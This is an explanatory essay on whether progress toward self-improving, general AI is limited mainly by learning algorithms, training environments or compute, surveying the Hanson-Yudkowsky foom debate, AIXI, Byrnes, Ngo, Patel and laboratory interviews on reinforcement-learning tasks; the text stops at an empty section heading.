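# Is advanced AI held back by missing algorithms, or by missing environments and data?

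## What the question asks and where it came from

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point when AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Forecasts of one usually assume a *general learner*: a system that can learn any cognitive task people can learn, from about as much experience as people need. Today's systems are uneven by that standard. They do expert work in software and mathematics, but their developers still want practice exercises in filing expense reports and making pivot tables. Barber and Denain reported this demand in early 2026, after interviewing 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI.

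One explanation is that models learn by the wrong method. A person who can write a compiler needs perhaps an hour to learn an expense system, so a learner that needs many graded attempts lacks something that people have. The other explanation is that models get good at whatever they practise, but nobody has yet built the practice material for most of what people do. A shortage of computing power is a third possible explanation, and outside observers can mistake it for either of the other two.

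### Good, Vinge and the 2008 debate

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good, a statistician, called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would need new ideas about the brain, or about thought, before they could build the first one, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning.

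*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) started from hardware instead. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady improvement of computers. He did not think hardware would be enough. The software would probably take many false starts, so he expected superhuman machines to arrive only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He also thought the decisive step might surprise the researchers who took it.

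Good's argument does not require a general learner. *Singularity-style AI* means AI that can do AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next. A system might gain this ability by practising AI research and little else. Barber and Denain mention training exercises of this kind, including one based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about what such a machine still lacks. Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *Re: Singularity* (1998) quotes an early version of Hanson's position. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, Hanson wrote, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would program AI nearly as well as the experts. Nobody can do this, he argued, so the field must depend on a great many small insights that take years to absorb. This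 is a fair point about the insights people already have, but it leaves open whether a big one remains undiscovered.

The best-known round came ten years later, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson argued that if a few key insights were enough for runaway improvement, this team should have achieved it. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that the outcome depends on recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement.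 He thought this loop was strong for human brains and weak for Engelbart's office software.

Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to advance AI enormously. He used *foom*, the word in the book's title, for an AI system that far surpasses human ability within weeks or even hours. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later retrospective on the forum LessWrong, documents his guess that a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson emphasized accumulated knowledge. He praised Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed facts about the world into a database by hand, and agreed with the lesson Lenat drew from his earlier work, that "AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little." A reader commenting on MinibearRex's rerun of *I Heart CYC*, the post in which Hanson made this case, objected that people start with very little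 built in and learn almost everything. If existing designs really were good enough, the reader added, the more likely obstacle was weak computers.

By 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on what they disagreed about. Hanson (2011) wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky saw the complete dominance of humans over chimpanzees as a sign that a change in brain design can matter enormously. Hanson replied that language and free hands let humans accumulate culture, which brings benefits only past a threshold, so no great redesign of the brain was necessary. He expected future machines to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

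Neither man's forecast was entirely correct. According to the LessWrong retrospective, Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which language models have far surpassed, and Hanson was right about computing power, which grew enormously over the following decade and drove much of the progress. Content turned out to matter a great deal, but as raw text that a network learns from by itself rather than as facts that engineers type in.

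### How a current model learns

Take a model that is to repair faulty software. It begins as a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*, which start at random values. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network reads an enormous body of text, public code included, and at each point predicts the next *token*, a word or a fragment of one. Training aims to make this quantity small:

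loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network gave that token based on all the tokens before it. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the network gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, a rule called an optimiser changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. By the end, the model has been trained on so many bugs alongside their fixes that it can often guess how a broken function should read, although it has never run a program and had it crash.

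The model gets that experience in the next stage, *reinforcement learning* (RL), which trains it on scored attempts so that behavior that earned reward becomes more likely. In the standard exercise, as Barber and Denain describe it, the model receives a snapshot of a code repository in which some tests fail, along with tools for reading files, editing them and running code. The repository and tools make up the *environment*, the setting in which the model acts and sees the consequences. The *task* is the objective set within it, here to make the failing tests pass. The *grader* is the program or model that scores the attempt, here a program that runs the tests.

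Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and two succeed. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is about 0.03. A simple RL rule compares each score with that average, so the two successes count as +0.97 each and the 62 failures as −0.03 each, and the update makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This is why the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries, and why one of them would drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

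The remaining terms now have something to attach to:

- The *training algorithm* is the rule and network design that turn experience into a trained model. It covers the network's architecture, the learning objective (such as the loss above) and the optimiser.
- *Data* is recorded material to learn from, such as the code and text the model read in pretraining.
- *Compute* is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token, so a network of 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
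- *Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Of two repair models that end up equally good, the one that practised on fewer repositories is more sample-efficient.
- *In-context learning* is picking up a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A repair model does this when it reads a project's style guide and follows it.
- *Continual learning* is going on acquiring lasting skills after deployment. A repair model with this ability would know the project better in its third month than in its first week.
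- The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and control over what it sees.

These categories overlap. When the repair model solves a task, engineers can save the whole attempt and train another model to imitate it. Barber and Denain report that laboratories do this, so an environment also produces data. A filter that removes broken or duplicate code from the pretraining text changes only the data, but the filter is itself an algorithm that someone had to invent. The grader may be a language model that marks answers against a rubric, in which case its quality depends on an earlier round of training. Even the distinction between "environment" and "task" isn't settled. One imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, so a count of environments isn't very informative by itself.

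Because of this leakage, researchers often group all gains at fixed compute, from better algorithms or better data, under the term *software progress*. They measure it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call something the bottleneck of AI progress may mean that it produced the largest share of past gains, that more of it would help most right now, or that it would still be missing if everything else were abundant. A hypothetical company shows how much these meanings can differ. Over three years, its bug-repair model went from fixing 10% of a standard set of bugs to fixing 60%. For each of three ingredients, its engineers estimate how much of that rise the ingredient explains, what spending another million dollars on it would add, and where the success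 rate would level off if that ingredient stayed at today's level and the other two were unlimited.

| Ingredient | Points of the past 50-point rise | Points from the next $1 million | Ceiling if frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| Environments and tasks | 10 | 6 | 93% |
| Training algorithm | 5 | 2 | 85% |

Compute explains most of the past improvement, practice tasks are the best purchase today, and the training algorithm sets the lowest limit on success. The algorithm could be the limit because, for example, the last repairs depend on unwritten habits in each customer's code. A new human colleague would learn those in a few weeks, but this model's weights stop changing when training ends. If success P is a function of algorithm, environments and compute, the columns correspond to each input's share of the past change in P, the slope of P today with respect to that input,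 and the limit of P as the other two inputs grow.

People debating this question easily shift between these meanings. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson because algorithms without huge compute had achieved almost nothing, which is a judgement about past gains. The same retrospective guesses that algorithms and data are now the biggest obstacles for companies already rich in compute, and the two claims can both be true. Barber and Denain call the creation of environments and tasks a "key bottleneck" because, without varied and well-made tasks, much of any extra RL compute would be wasted. That claim is about what limits gains now, and it does not settle whether more tasks alone would produce a general learner.

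The historical shares are also less certain than they look in the table, because the inputs multiply one another's effects. One reader of the LessWrong retrospective imagined sending either modern chips or only the research papers back to 2008, and thought people could have made a lot of progress with the papers on the hardware of the day. The share credited to compute therefore depends partly on whether one imagines taking away the chips or the papers.

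### What each answer implies for forecasts

If the missing piece is an idea, a small group could find it suddenly and cheaply. The data centres needed to exploit it already exist, so past trends would give little warning of when it would arrive. An AI system that could find such ideas itself might improve without waiting for new hardware, which is the route to the fast, local takeoff Yudkowsky describes. The main reason for doubt comes from Hanson, who reads the economics of innovation as showing that advances of very wide scope are rare and usually need many small supporting ones before they yield economic gains. Even a real breakthrough might then take years of tuning.

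If missing environments are the bottleneck, progress would probably be gradual, field by field. Coding and mathematics came early because a program can check the answers, and office work is following. Fields where nobody knows how to write a reliable grader would come late. The pace would depend on skilled people and on quality control, which one founder told Barber and Denain was the biggest obstacle to producing more tasks. This fits Hanson's view, recorded in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. The prediction of gradual progress depends heavily on practice in one field helping little in another. Another founder said that mathematics tasks transfer rather poorly, but that is only one person's impression. If transfer turned out to be strong, training in a modest number of fields might be enough for the rest.

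If compute is what's missing, progress depends on capital, chip factories and electric power, and outsiders can see it coming. A self-improving system would need time to buy, build or steal hardware. Some researchers in 1992 suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which would have left the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge considered the possibility that, if they were right, runaway self-improvement might never happen.

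A forecaster can't consider only one of these inputs, because a gain in one changes how much of the others is needed. A training algorithm that learned from as few examples as humans do would need far fewer graded tasks in each field, so a new idea could abruptly end a shortage of environments. Practice on enough different tasks might also teach a model how to learn, in which case training in those environments would produce the missing algorithm.

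## Arguments that a learning algorithm is missing

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a general learning algorithm called AIXI, but no computer can run it. So the claim that AI lacks an algorithm is a claim about efficiency, namely that nobody has a general learner that runs on affordable hardware.

### A general learner that nobody can run

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on a particular measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is:

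Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns its next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ.
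- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 30 bits counts for about a billionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. On average across all the environments, an agent that bets on the shorter rule does better.

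The measure gives far more weight to learning than to any single skill. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action was rewarded after each observation, picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

AIXI picks its actions with the same weights. At step k, planning ahead to step m, it chooses:

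aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, q is a program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program that prints exactly the given observations and rewards when a universal computer runs it with AIXI's actions as input. The formula is easiest to read from the right. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its history, gives shorter ones more weight, and uses them to predict where each course of action would lead. It then works backwards from step m, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the action with the highest expected total reward at each step. Given an unfamiliar expense system, it would try buttons for as long as the information was worth the effort, then file the expenses.

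The predicting half of this, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s, learns very fast. If a predictor that already knows the true process makes M mistakes, Solomonoff's method makes at most M plus some multiple of √M. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) recounts this result.

The search through programs is difficult because some programs run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish all of these from programs that are merely slow. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that no algorithm can find even a nearly optimal policy in general. It also constructs a nearly optimal version that a machine can compute "in the limit", which means the machine revises its answer until it eventually settles on one, but nobody can tell when it has settled. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes Hutter's more practical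 version, which ignores programs above a certain length and limits their running time. A computer can run this version in principle, but a length limit of 1,000 bits, roughly one sentence of plain text, still allows more than 10³⁰⁰ candidate programs.

Theory therefore shows that general learning is possible, but offers little guidance on how to do it efficiently. It also offers some support for current methods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, treats pretraining as a practical approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, on the grounds that a large network has to find short descriptions of very varied data to learn to predict it. Adding planning gives something like AIXI. The report calls these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear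 weaknesses of today's models. I would add that two methods can approach the same ideal with unlimited compute and still differ by a factor of a million in how many examples they need.

### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain is an affordable learner, and it is the main reason to expect that a better algorithm exists. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), makes the case at length. (The second essay in the pair is about whether such an AI would be safe.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

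1. Some eight billion people carry copies of essentially one brain design. With no change to that design, people invented farming, science, computers and rockets.
2. The design is compact. It has to fit in the genome, and not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and humans. Byrnes thinks the core of it is a single learning algorithm that runs more or less uniformly across the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and starts from random connections.
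3. This algorithm reaches general competence from little data.
4. Language models don't use it. Their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, so they run into trouble where human knowledge stops.
5. A far better learning algorithm therefore remains to be discovered, and a small group could discover it.

Byrnes uses the example of running a restaurant. People who expect language models to become able to do this usually propose a research project, either collecting emails and files from many successful owners or building a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human owner ever did either. An AI with the brain's algorithm would take over the restaurant and work out how to run it.

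The claim about compactness is true, but a compact design can still be very hard to find. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is a generous upper limit on the size of the design. The code that defines and trains a simple language model fits in a few hundred lines. The brain's learning rule could be thousands of times more intricate than that and still fit in the genome, and evolution may have tuned a very large number of its details.

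Many people reply that the comparison with a newborn is unfair because evolution was the brain's pretraining. In its simplest form, this is hard to believe, because the genome holds only 750 megabytes. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 250 times as much. The genome is too small to hold that much knowledge of the world, but it could encode a good way to learn, along with some instincts and drives. If that's right, the appeal to evolution supports Byrnes's main point, that people have a better learning algorithm, and the only remaining disagreement is over how easily engineers could find another one.

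Culture is a more serious problem for Byrnes's argument, as it was for Yudkowsky's when Hanson raised it. Developing farming and rockets took very many people thousands of years. Genewein and colleagues separate genetic from cultural evolution for this reason, and they credit culture with much more of the recent gains in human ability. Byrnes can answer that human brains produced the culture too, with no outside teacher. But that shows only that the algorithm is good enough for a civilisation with time to experiment, not that a single copy on one computer would make much progress in a year.

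The DeepMind report describes a thought experiment in which a model reads as much text as today's models do, but all of it is limited to scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. I agree, but the test would be hard for people too. They needed more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, even with telescopes, laboratories and each other's help. If the model failed, the cause could be a bad learning algorithm or the lack of an environment in which to run experiments.

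Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that language models work so differently from the brain. One suggested that the cortex and the transformer, the standard network for language models, do roughly the same thing, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, language models lack the structures beneath the cortex, but engineers might be able to add an equivalent. Another pointed out that several different network designs perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that scale matters more than design. A third replied that all these designs may share one limitation because they share one general approach. RL also weakens the claim that models only imitate, since a model rewarded for correct proofs can find proofs that nobody wrote.

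Even if the algorithm exists, no one knows when it will be discovered. Neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found it. But experiments at the right scale only recently became cheap enough for many more groups to try. One rough estimate from 2025 put a human lifetime of brain activity at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the price of that much compute at about $200,000 then and possibly $30,000 five years later.

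### How much practice a skill takes

People learn from far less experience than machines do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would have heard about 130 million by the age of 18. Frontier models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and 20 trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words, more than 100,000 times what the child heard.

Games give a cleaner comparison because people and machines practise the same thing. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay from November 2025, says it played 60,000 years of games against itself. The essay compares this with a deliberately absurd case, a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which adds up to 23 years of continuous play. AlphaStar still needed more than 2,500 times as much. If the professional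 had practised for a more realistic ten years at six hours a day, the ratio would be about 24,000. AlphaStar also had a head start, because it first learned to imitate a large collection of human games.

These ratios leave out the child's about 100,000 waking hours of sight, sound and touch, though that can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind learn to talk too. The training run also covers much more than a child's English, including law, chemistry, programming and dozens of other languages, and nobody can tell from this comparison how little text would be enough for ordinary conversation. Developers had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful. The StarCraft player already knew what a soldier, a wall and an ambush were before starting the game.

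A fairer test is to give an experienced adult and a fully trained model the same new task. The adult usually still needs fewer attempts, partly because the model learns so little from each one. In the earlier bug-repair example, where 2 attempts in 64 succeed, each pass-or-fail grade carries about 0.2 bits of information on average. A programmer whose fix fails will read the error message, realise which assumption was wrong and avoid that kind of mistake in future. When a project takes a month, a single pass-or-fail grade at the end gives the model very little to learn from.

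This is an argument both for a better algorithm that works out which step caused the failure and for better environments, because a grader that comments on each step would give the existing algorithm more to learn from. The gap in sample efficiency is real, but it doesn't show which of the two would close it with fewer resources.

The forum essay goes much further, putting the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. One of its supporting claims, that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, now looks doubtful. Genewein and colleagues, in a later revision of their report, list several candidates in mathematics, including a proposed computer-checkable proof of a well-known conjecture about quantum computing. The essay's point about speed still holds, since these systems needed far more training material than any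 mathematician could read.

Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because its opponents were few enough to meet it repeatedly and learn its habits. AlphaStar, whose training was over, couldn't learn theirs. This is anecdotal, but people who try to use language models at work describe the same inability to learn after training.

### Learning on the job

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known version of this complaint in a June essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to help produce the show, using language models to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten on all of these tasks. He would accept that from a new employee, who would improve, but the model would make the same mistakes in six months whatever he told it. He thinks people are useful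 at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes one mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker from them. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, but Patel says it's the only way users can teach a language model anything.

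If a model can't learn after release, its developers have to build in every skill beforehand. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces the dilemma Patel drew from this. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make it pointless for laboratories to buy practice environments, or they won't, and human-level AI isn't close.

I don't think the dilemma holds. A model could learn one skill in advance, AI research, and then help find the algorithm that makes other advance training unnecessary. A commenter on Patel's first essay expected this. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does by 2032. The commenter gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because automated programmers would speed up the research. It's also unclear how many jobs depend on this kind of learning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety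 researcher, replied to Patel that AI programmers in mid-2025 did worse than humans who had only three hours for a task. Three hours is too short for on-the-job learning to explain much of the difference.

Greenblatt also rejected the idea that machine learning and human learning differ in kind. He guessed that people mostly learn by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what RL does. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at getting a lot out of each lesson, though both abilities were improving. For Patel's own podcast tasks, he thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) with a bit of RL would probably work, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

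### Ways to let a finished model learn

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that a model with frozen weights won't reach human level, even with today's tools around it. They expect researchers to fix this by extending current methods, and several extensions have been proposed. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture.

The simplest approach is a longer context, so that the model can refer back to everything that has happened. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. Designs such as Mamba instead compress the past into a running summary of fixed size. Computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary can't hold everything.

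Written memory takes fewer resources. The harness lets the model keep notes and search them later, much as a company keeps manuals. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, and point out that storing any result that saves future effort can make a system more capable without changing its weights. Patel's saxophone analogy is an objection to this remedy. He also describes a failure from programming, where notes ought to work best. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would summarise a long session and then undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it. It is hard to know in advance which details will matter and so belong in the notes.

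Another approach updates the model's weights during use, taking small optimiser steps on the text it processes or the feedback it receives. This could in principle store skills that nobody can put into words. The main danger is *catastrophic forgetting*. Because the same weights serve many purposes, an update that teaches the model one client's invoice format can damage an unrelated ability. In a cruder version, the developer collects material from real jobs and retrains the model every week, and later every day.

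Nested learning, which researchers at Google proposed in 2025, tries to limit forgetting by updating different parts of a network at different rates. Fast parts adapt within a conversation, while slow parts change rarely and hold lasting knowledge. The method still needs a rule for choosing which lessons pass from the fast parts to the slow ones, and a bad rule would bring the forgetting back or leave the model with only short-term memory.

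All of these give a model somewhere to store what it learns, which is different from learning a lot from each example. A model that updated its weights all day but needed 2,500 times as much practice as a person would still be impractical to train on the job.

For this reason some people look to in-context learning, where models already learn quickly. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions became good once he had rewritten one and shown it the result. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned. If the session never had to end, models might already be able to learn continually. Greenblatt considers this a very plausible route to continual learning. Nothing in theory rules it out either, since the theoretical agent AIXI learns only by applying a fixed rule for choosing actions to a longer history.

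An employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words each working day gets through about 3.75 million words in six months, or some 5 million tokens. That is 50 times as long as a session of 100,000 tokens, and a standard transformer would need about 2,500 times as many comparisons between tokens to process it. More efficient designs or better hardware could plausibly handle that. The more serious doubt is whether models learn anything really new from their context, or whether the examples mostly activate what they learned in training. Patel's model had been trained on a vast number of essays, so a page of his prose may only have indicated which familiar style to use. The saxophone would be a better test, as would any task unlike those in the training data.

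## Arguments that suitable environments are missing

Even if engineers had a network design that could, with the right weights, learn anything a person can, they would still have to find those weights, and training only finds weights that help with the tasks the network is trained on. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) argued that forecasters focus too much on compute and algorithms and too little on training environments. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is close in meaning to a general learner.) He published the essay a few weeks after OpenAI described GPT-3, the language model that most complicated his argument.

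### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo pictures training as a walk across a *loss landscape*. For a network with only two weights, every pair of values is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is the loss, so low ground means good performance. Each optimiser update is a small step downhill. The same idea applies to networks with billions of weights, although their landscapes can't be drawn. What the network trains on determines the shape of the landscape, so a different game produces a different landscape.

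Whether an environment produces general learners depends on how much better they would do in it than narrow specialists, and on whether training can reach them through small improvements without getting stuck where every small change makes the loss worse. Suppose a network trains on a thousand video games. A system that works out the rules of each new game might score best of all. But a separate trick for each game also lowers the loss, and does so from the start, whereas a partly formed general learner may not lower it at all. Training could then end with a thousand tricks, even though a better solution exists.

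The *easy paths hypothesis* is that many environments both strongly reward general intelligence and let a learner reach it through gradual improvement. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among collections of many separate tasks, so designers would need to find particular features that keep a learner from settling into narrow skills. Ngo assumes optimisers much like today's and networks with few built-in assumptions about the world. The assumption about optimisers matters because a perfect one would find the best solution even if gradual improvement didn't lead there.

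His first argument for hard paths is the history of AI. Researchers kept choosing tasks that seemed to require general intelligence, and chess, Go and StarCraft each turned out not to. Training on them produced systems that were useless outside the game. Neural networks become good at exactly what the feedback rewards, and a large one can even memorise random feedback. The loss is always measured on some specific task, so there is no principled way to reward a network for being good at tasks it hasn't seen. *Regularisation*, a family of methods that discourage a network from memorising its examples, helps with new examples of the same task. Nobody knew whether it would also help networks generalise to very different tasks, as people do with mathematics, which evolution never selected them for.

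This is good evidence against training on a single game. Anyone who proposes a set of tasks that will surely require general intelligence should explain why they'll do better than the people who proposed chess. It is weaker evidence against training on a very large and varied collection of tasks, which hardly anyone had tried by 2020.

Ngo argues that human evolution is not evidence that suitable environments arise easily, even though nobody designed the ancestral environment to produce scientists, because only planets where scientists evolved have anyone to ask the question. Whether half of all planets with animals eventually produce a scientific species or only one in a billion does, every scientist will come from a planet that did, so scientists can't use that fact to tell which kind of universe they live in. This removes some evidence that suitable environments arise easily, but it doesn't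 show that they are rare. The argument also depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence. Some philosophers think a hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, in which case scientists should favour the universe where half of these planets succeed.

Ngo thinks many details of human evolution look special, which makes them weaker support for the idea that there are easy paths to general intelligence. His list, which he calls incomplete, includes large groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, the need to catch people who break norms, nimble fingers and a flexible voice. If general intelligence required most of these at once, designers would have to reproduce many conditions without knowing which ones matter.

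Ngo adds a thought experiment. Suppose another species had as many neurons as a human, with no increase in size, weight or energy use, and its brain then evolved for a hundred million years while its body stayed the same and people stayed away. Almost any species would get better at its own way of life, but Ngo expects that most would never do advanced mathematics. A solitary animal has little use for language, one without hands has little use for tools, and one that quickly learned to dominate its neighbours might gain nothing from further intelligence. Nobody can run this experiment, so it mainly makes an intuition precise. Ngo also admits that the anthropic problem applies here too. Chimpanzees share most of their evolutionary history with people, and even distant animals share sexual selection and a limited store of DNA, which might push evolution towards general solutions. If many species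 did succeed, the cause could be something a computer simulation lacks.

AI developers have an advantage over evolution because they can choose the environment. They can give a model human language instead of waiting for it to invent one. Ngo expected other parts of a suitable environment to be harder to supply. Even the best video games were far from letting players pick up any object and use it in any way. A model might also need thousands or millions of example theories to learn to invent scientific theories rather than repeat known ones.

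### Objections from the essay's readers

A commenter on the essay denied that a lack of environments was holding AI back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a program that implemented the rules. Researchers still struggled with Montezuma's Revenge, one of the 57 Atari games in a standard test set, and adding hundreds more Atari games wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's Universe had offered a huge range of games and websites to practise on, but agents failed there anyway. GPT-3's training ended before it had used all the collected text even once. In RL, more compute provides more data, because a faster computer can play more games. The commenter thought hardly any researcher would have named a lack of unsolved environments as the main problem.

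Ngo replied that progress on existing environments is little evidence of what better ones would do. He accepted that environments were a much less convincing bottleneck at the time, and said his claim was mostly about the coming decades. He asked whether anyone would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI if the field suddenly had 10,000 times as much compute and the algorithms of ten years later. He also suggested a dataset that might have helped even in 2020: GPT-3's training text with careful notes on which passages were good reasoning.

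Byrnes, whose case for a brain-like algorithm came up earlier, disagreed that suitable environments are missing. The evolution of language had a chicken-and-egg problem, because speaking and listening are each useless without the other. An AI that reads human text doesn't have that problem. GPT-3 had learned a wide range of human concepts just from predicting text, so he thought it was limited by its architecture, not its environment. He thought the same text prediction task might produce AGI with a different architecture and learning algorithm.

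Ngo and Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI safety research, disagreed. They thought a network learns to reason because its task requires it. If a transformer became very good at predicting text without learning to reason, that would suggest that text prediction doesn't require much reasoning, and a new architecture trained on the same task probably wouldn't learn to reason either. Byrnes pointed out that transformers learn more than older networks from the same data, so a later design could presumably learn more still. Ngo accepted that architectures would become more powerful, but he thought that what a transformer learns has to come from the environment, since nobody writes knowledge of grammar into it.

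Shah conceded that the plausibility of hard paths was a central reason he expected AGI later than many colleagues did, and said that GPT-3's generality had recently moved him towards earlier dates. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. He still compared it to Deep Blue, another system that did surprisingly well at a task while arguably being unable to reason, though he called it significantly weaker evidence.

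Another reader asked whether the general part of human intelligence might come more from the environment than from the brain, since people grow up surrounded by the writing, art and music of earlier generations. If so, a model trained on that record already has the most important part of the human environment, and the fingers, hunting and cooked meat on Ngo's list matter much less.

### What reinforcement learning on graded tasks changed

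Since 2024, laboratories have come close to testing this disagreement. They took transformers that had learned to predict text and trained them with RL on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) quotes the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report that its model developed advanced problem-solving strategies by itself once it had the right incentives.

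This result supports Shah and Ngo's view fairly well, since the models became far better at reasoning when the task changed and the architecture stayed much the same. It also counts against the blunt claim that transformers can't reason. But it isn't a clean test, because RL has a different learning objective from text prediction, so the training algorithm changed along with the task. Byrnes also had a demanding kind of reasoning in mind, in which a system builds and revises a model of its situation as it works, and a good score on checkable problems doesn't prove that a system does this.

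The long comment was probably right about 2020. Many mathematics problems and code repositories with tests already existed, but RL on them achieved little until it could start from a strong pretrained model. The comment's remark about what researchers would name as their main problem no longer holds. Once the models were good enough, useful tasks became scarce, and by early 2026 people at the laboratories and their suppliers were telling Barber and Denain about the shortage. Ngo had said his claim was mostly about the coming decades, but the shortage appeared in under six years.

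The evidence on easy and hard paths is more mixed. Laboratories buy practice tasks for one office application after another, as we would expect if the paths were hard. Yet the tasks that produced the improvement in reasoning were quite ordinary, and nobody had to simulate a tribe of hunters to create them. A later section describes better evidence, from experiments that vary the environments while holding the algorithm fixed.

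Many people infer from the shortage that a sudden supply of good environments would make AI progress jump. They say that RL has so far used very poor environments because companies couldn't get decent ones quickly enough. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, argues that better environments are unlikely to make progress faster than the existing trend. He could be right even if environments are the main bottleneck, since the trend may already include steady improvement in the tasks that laboratories train on.

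### Whether human text is a foundation or a detour

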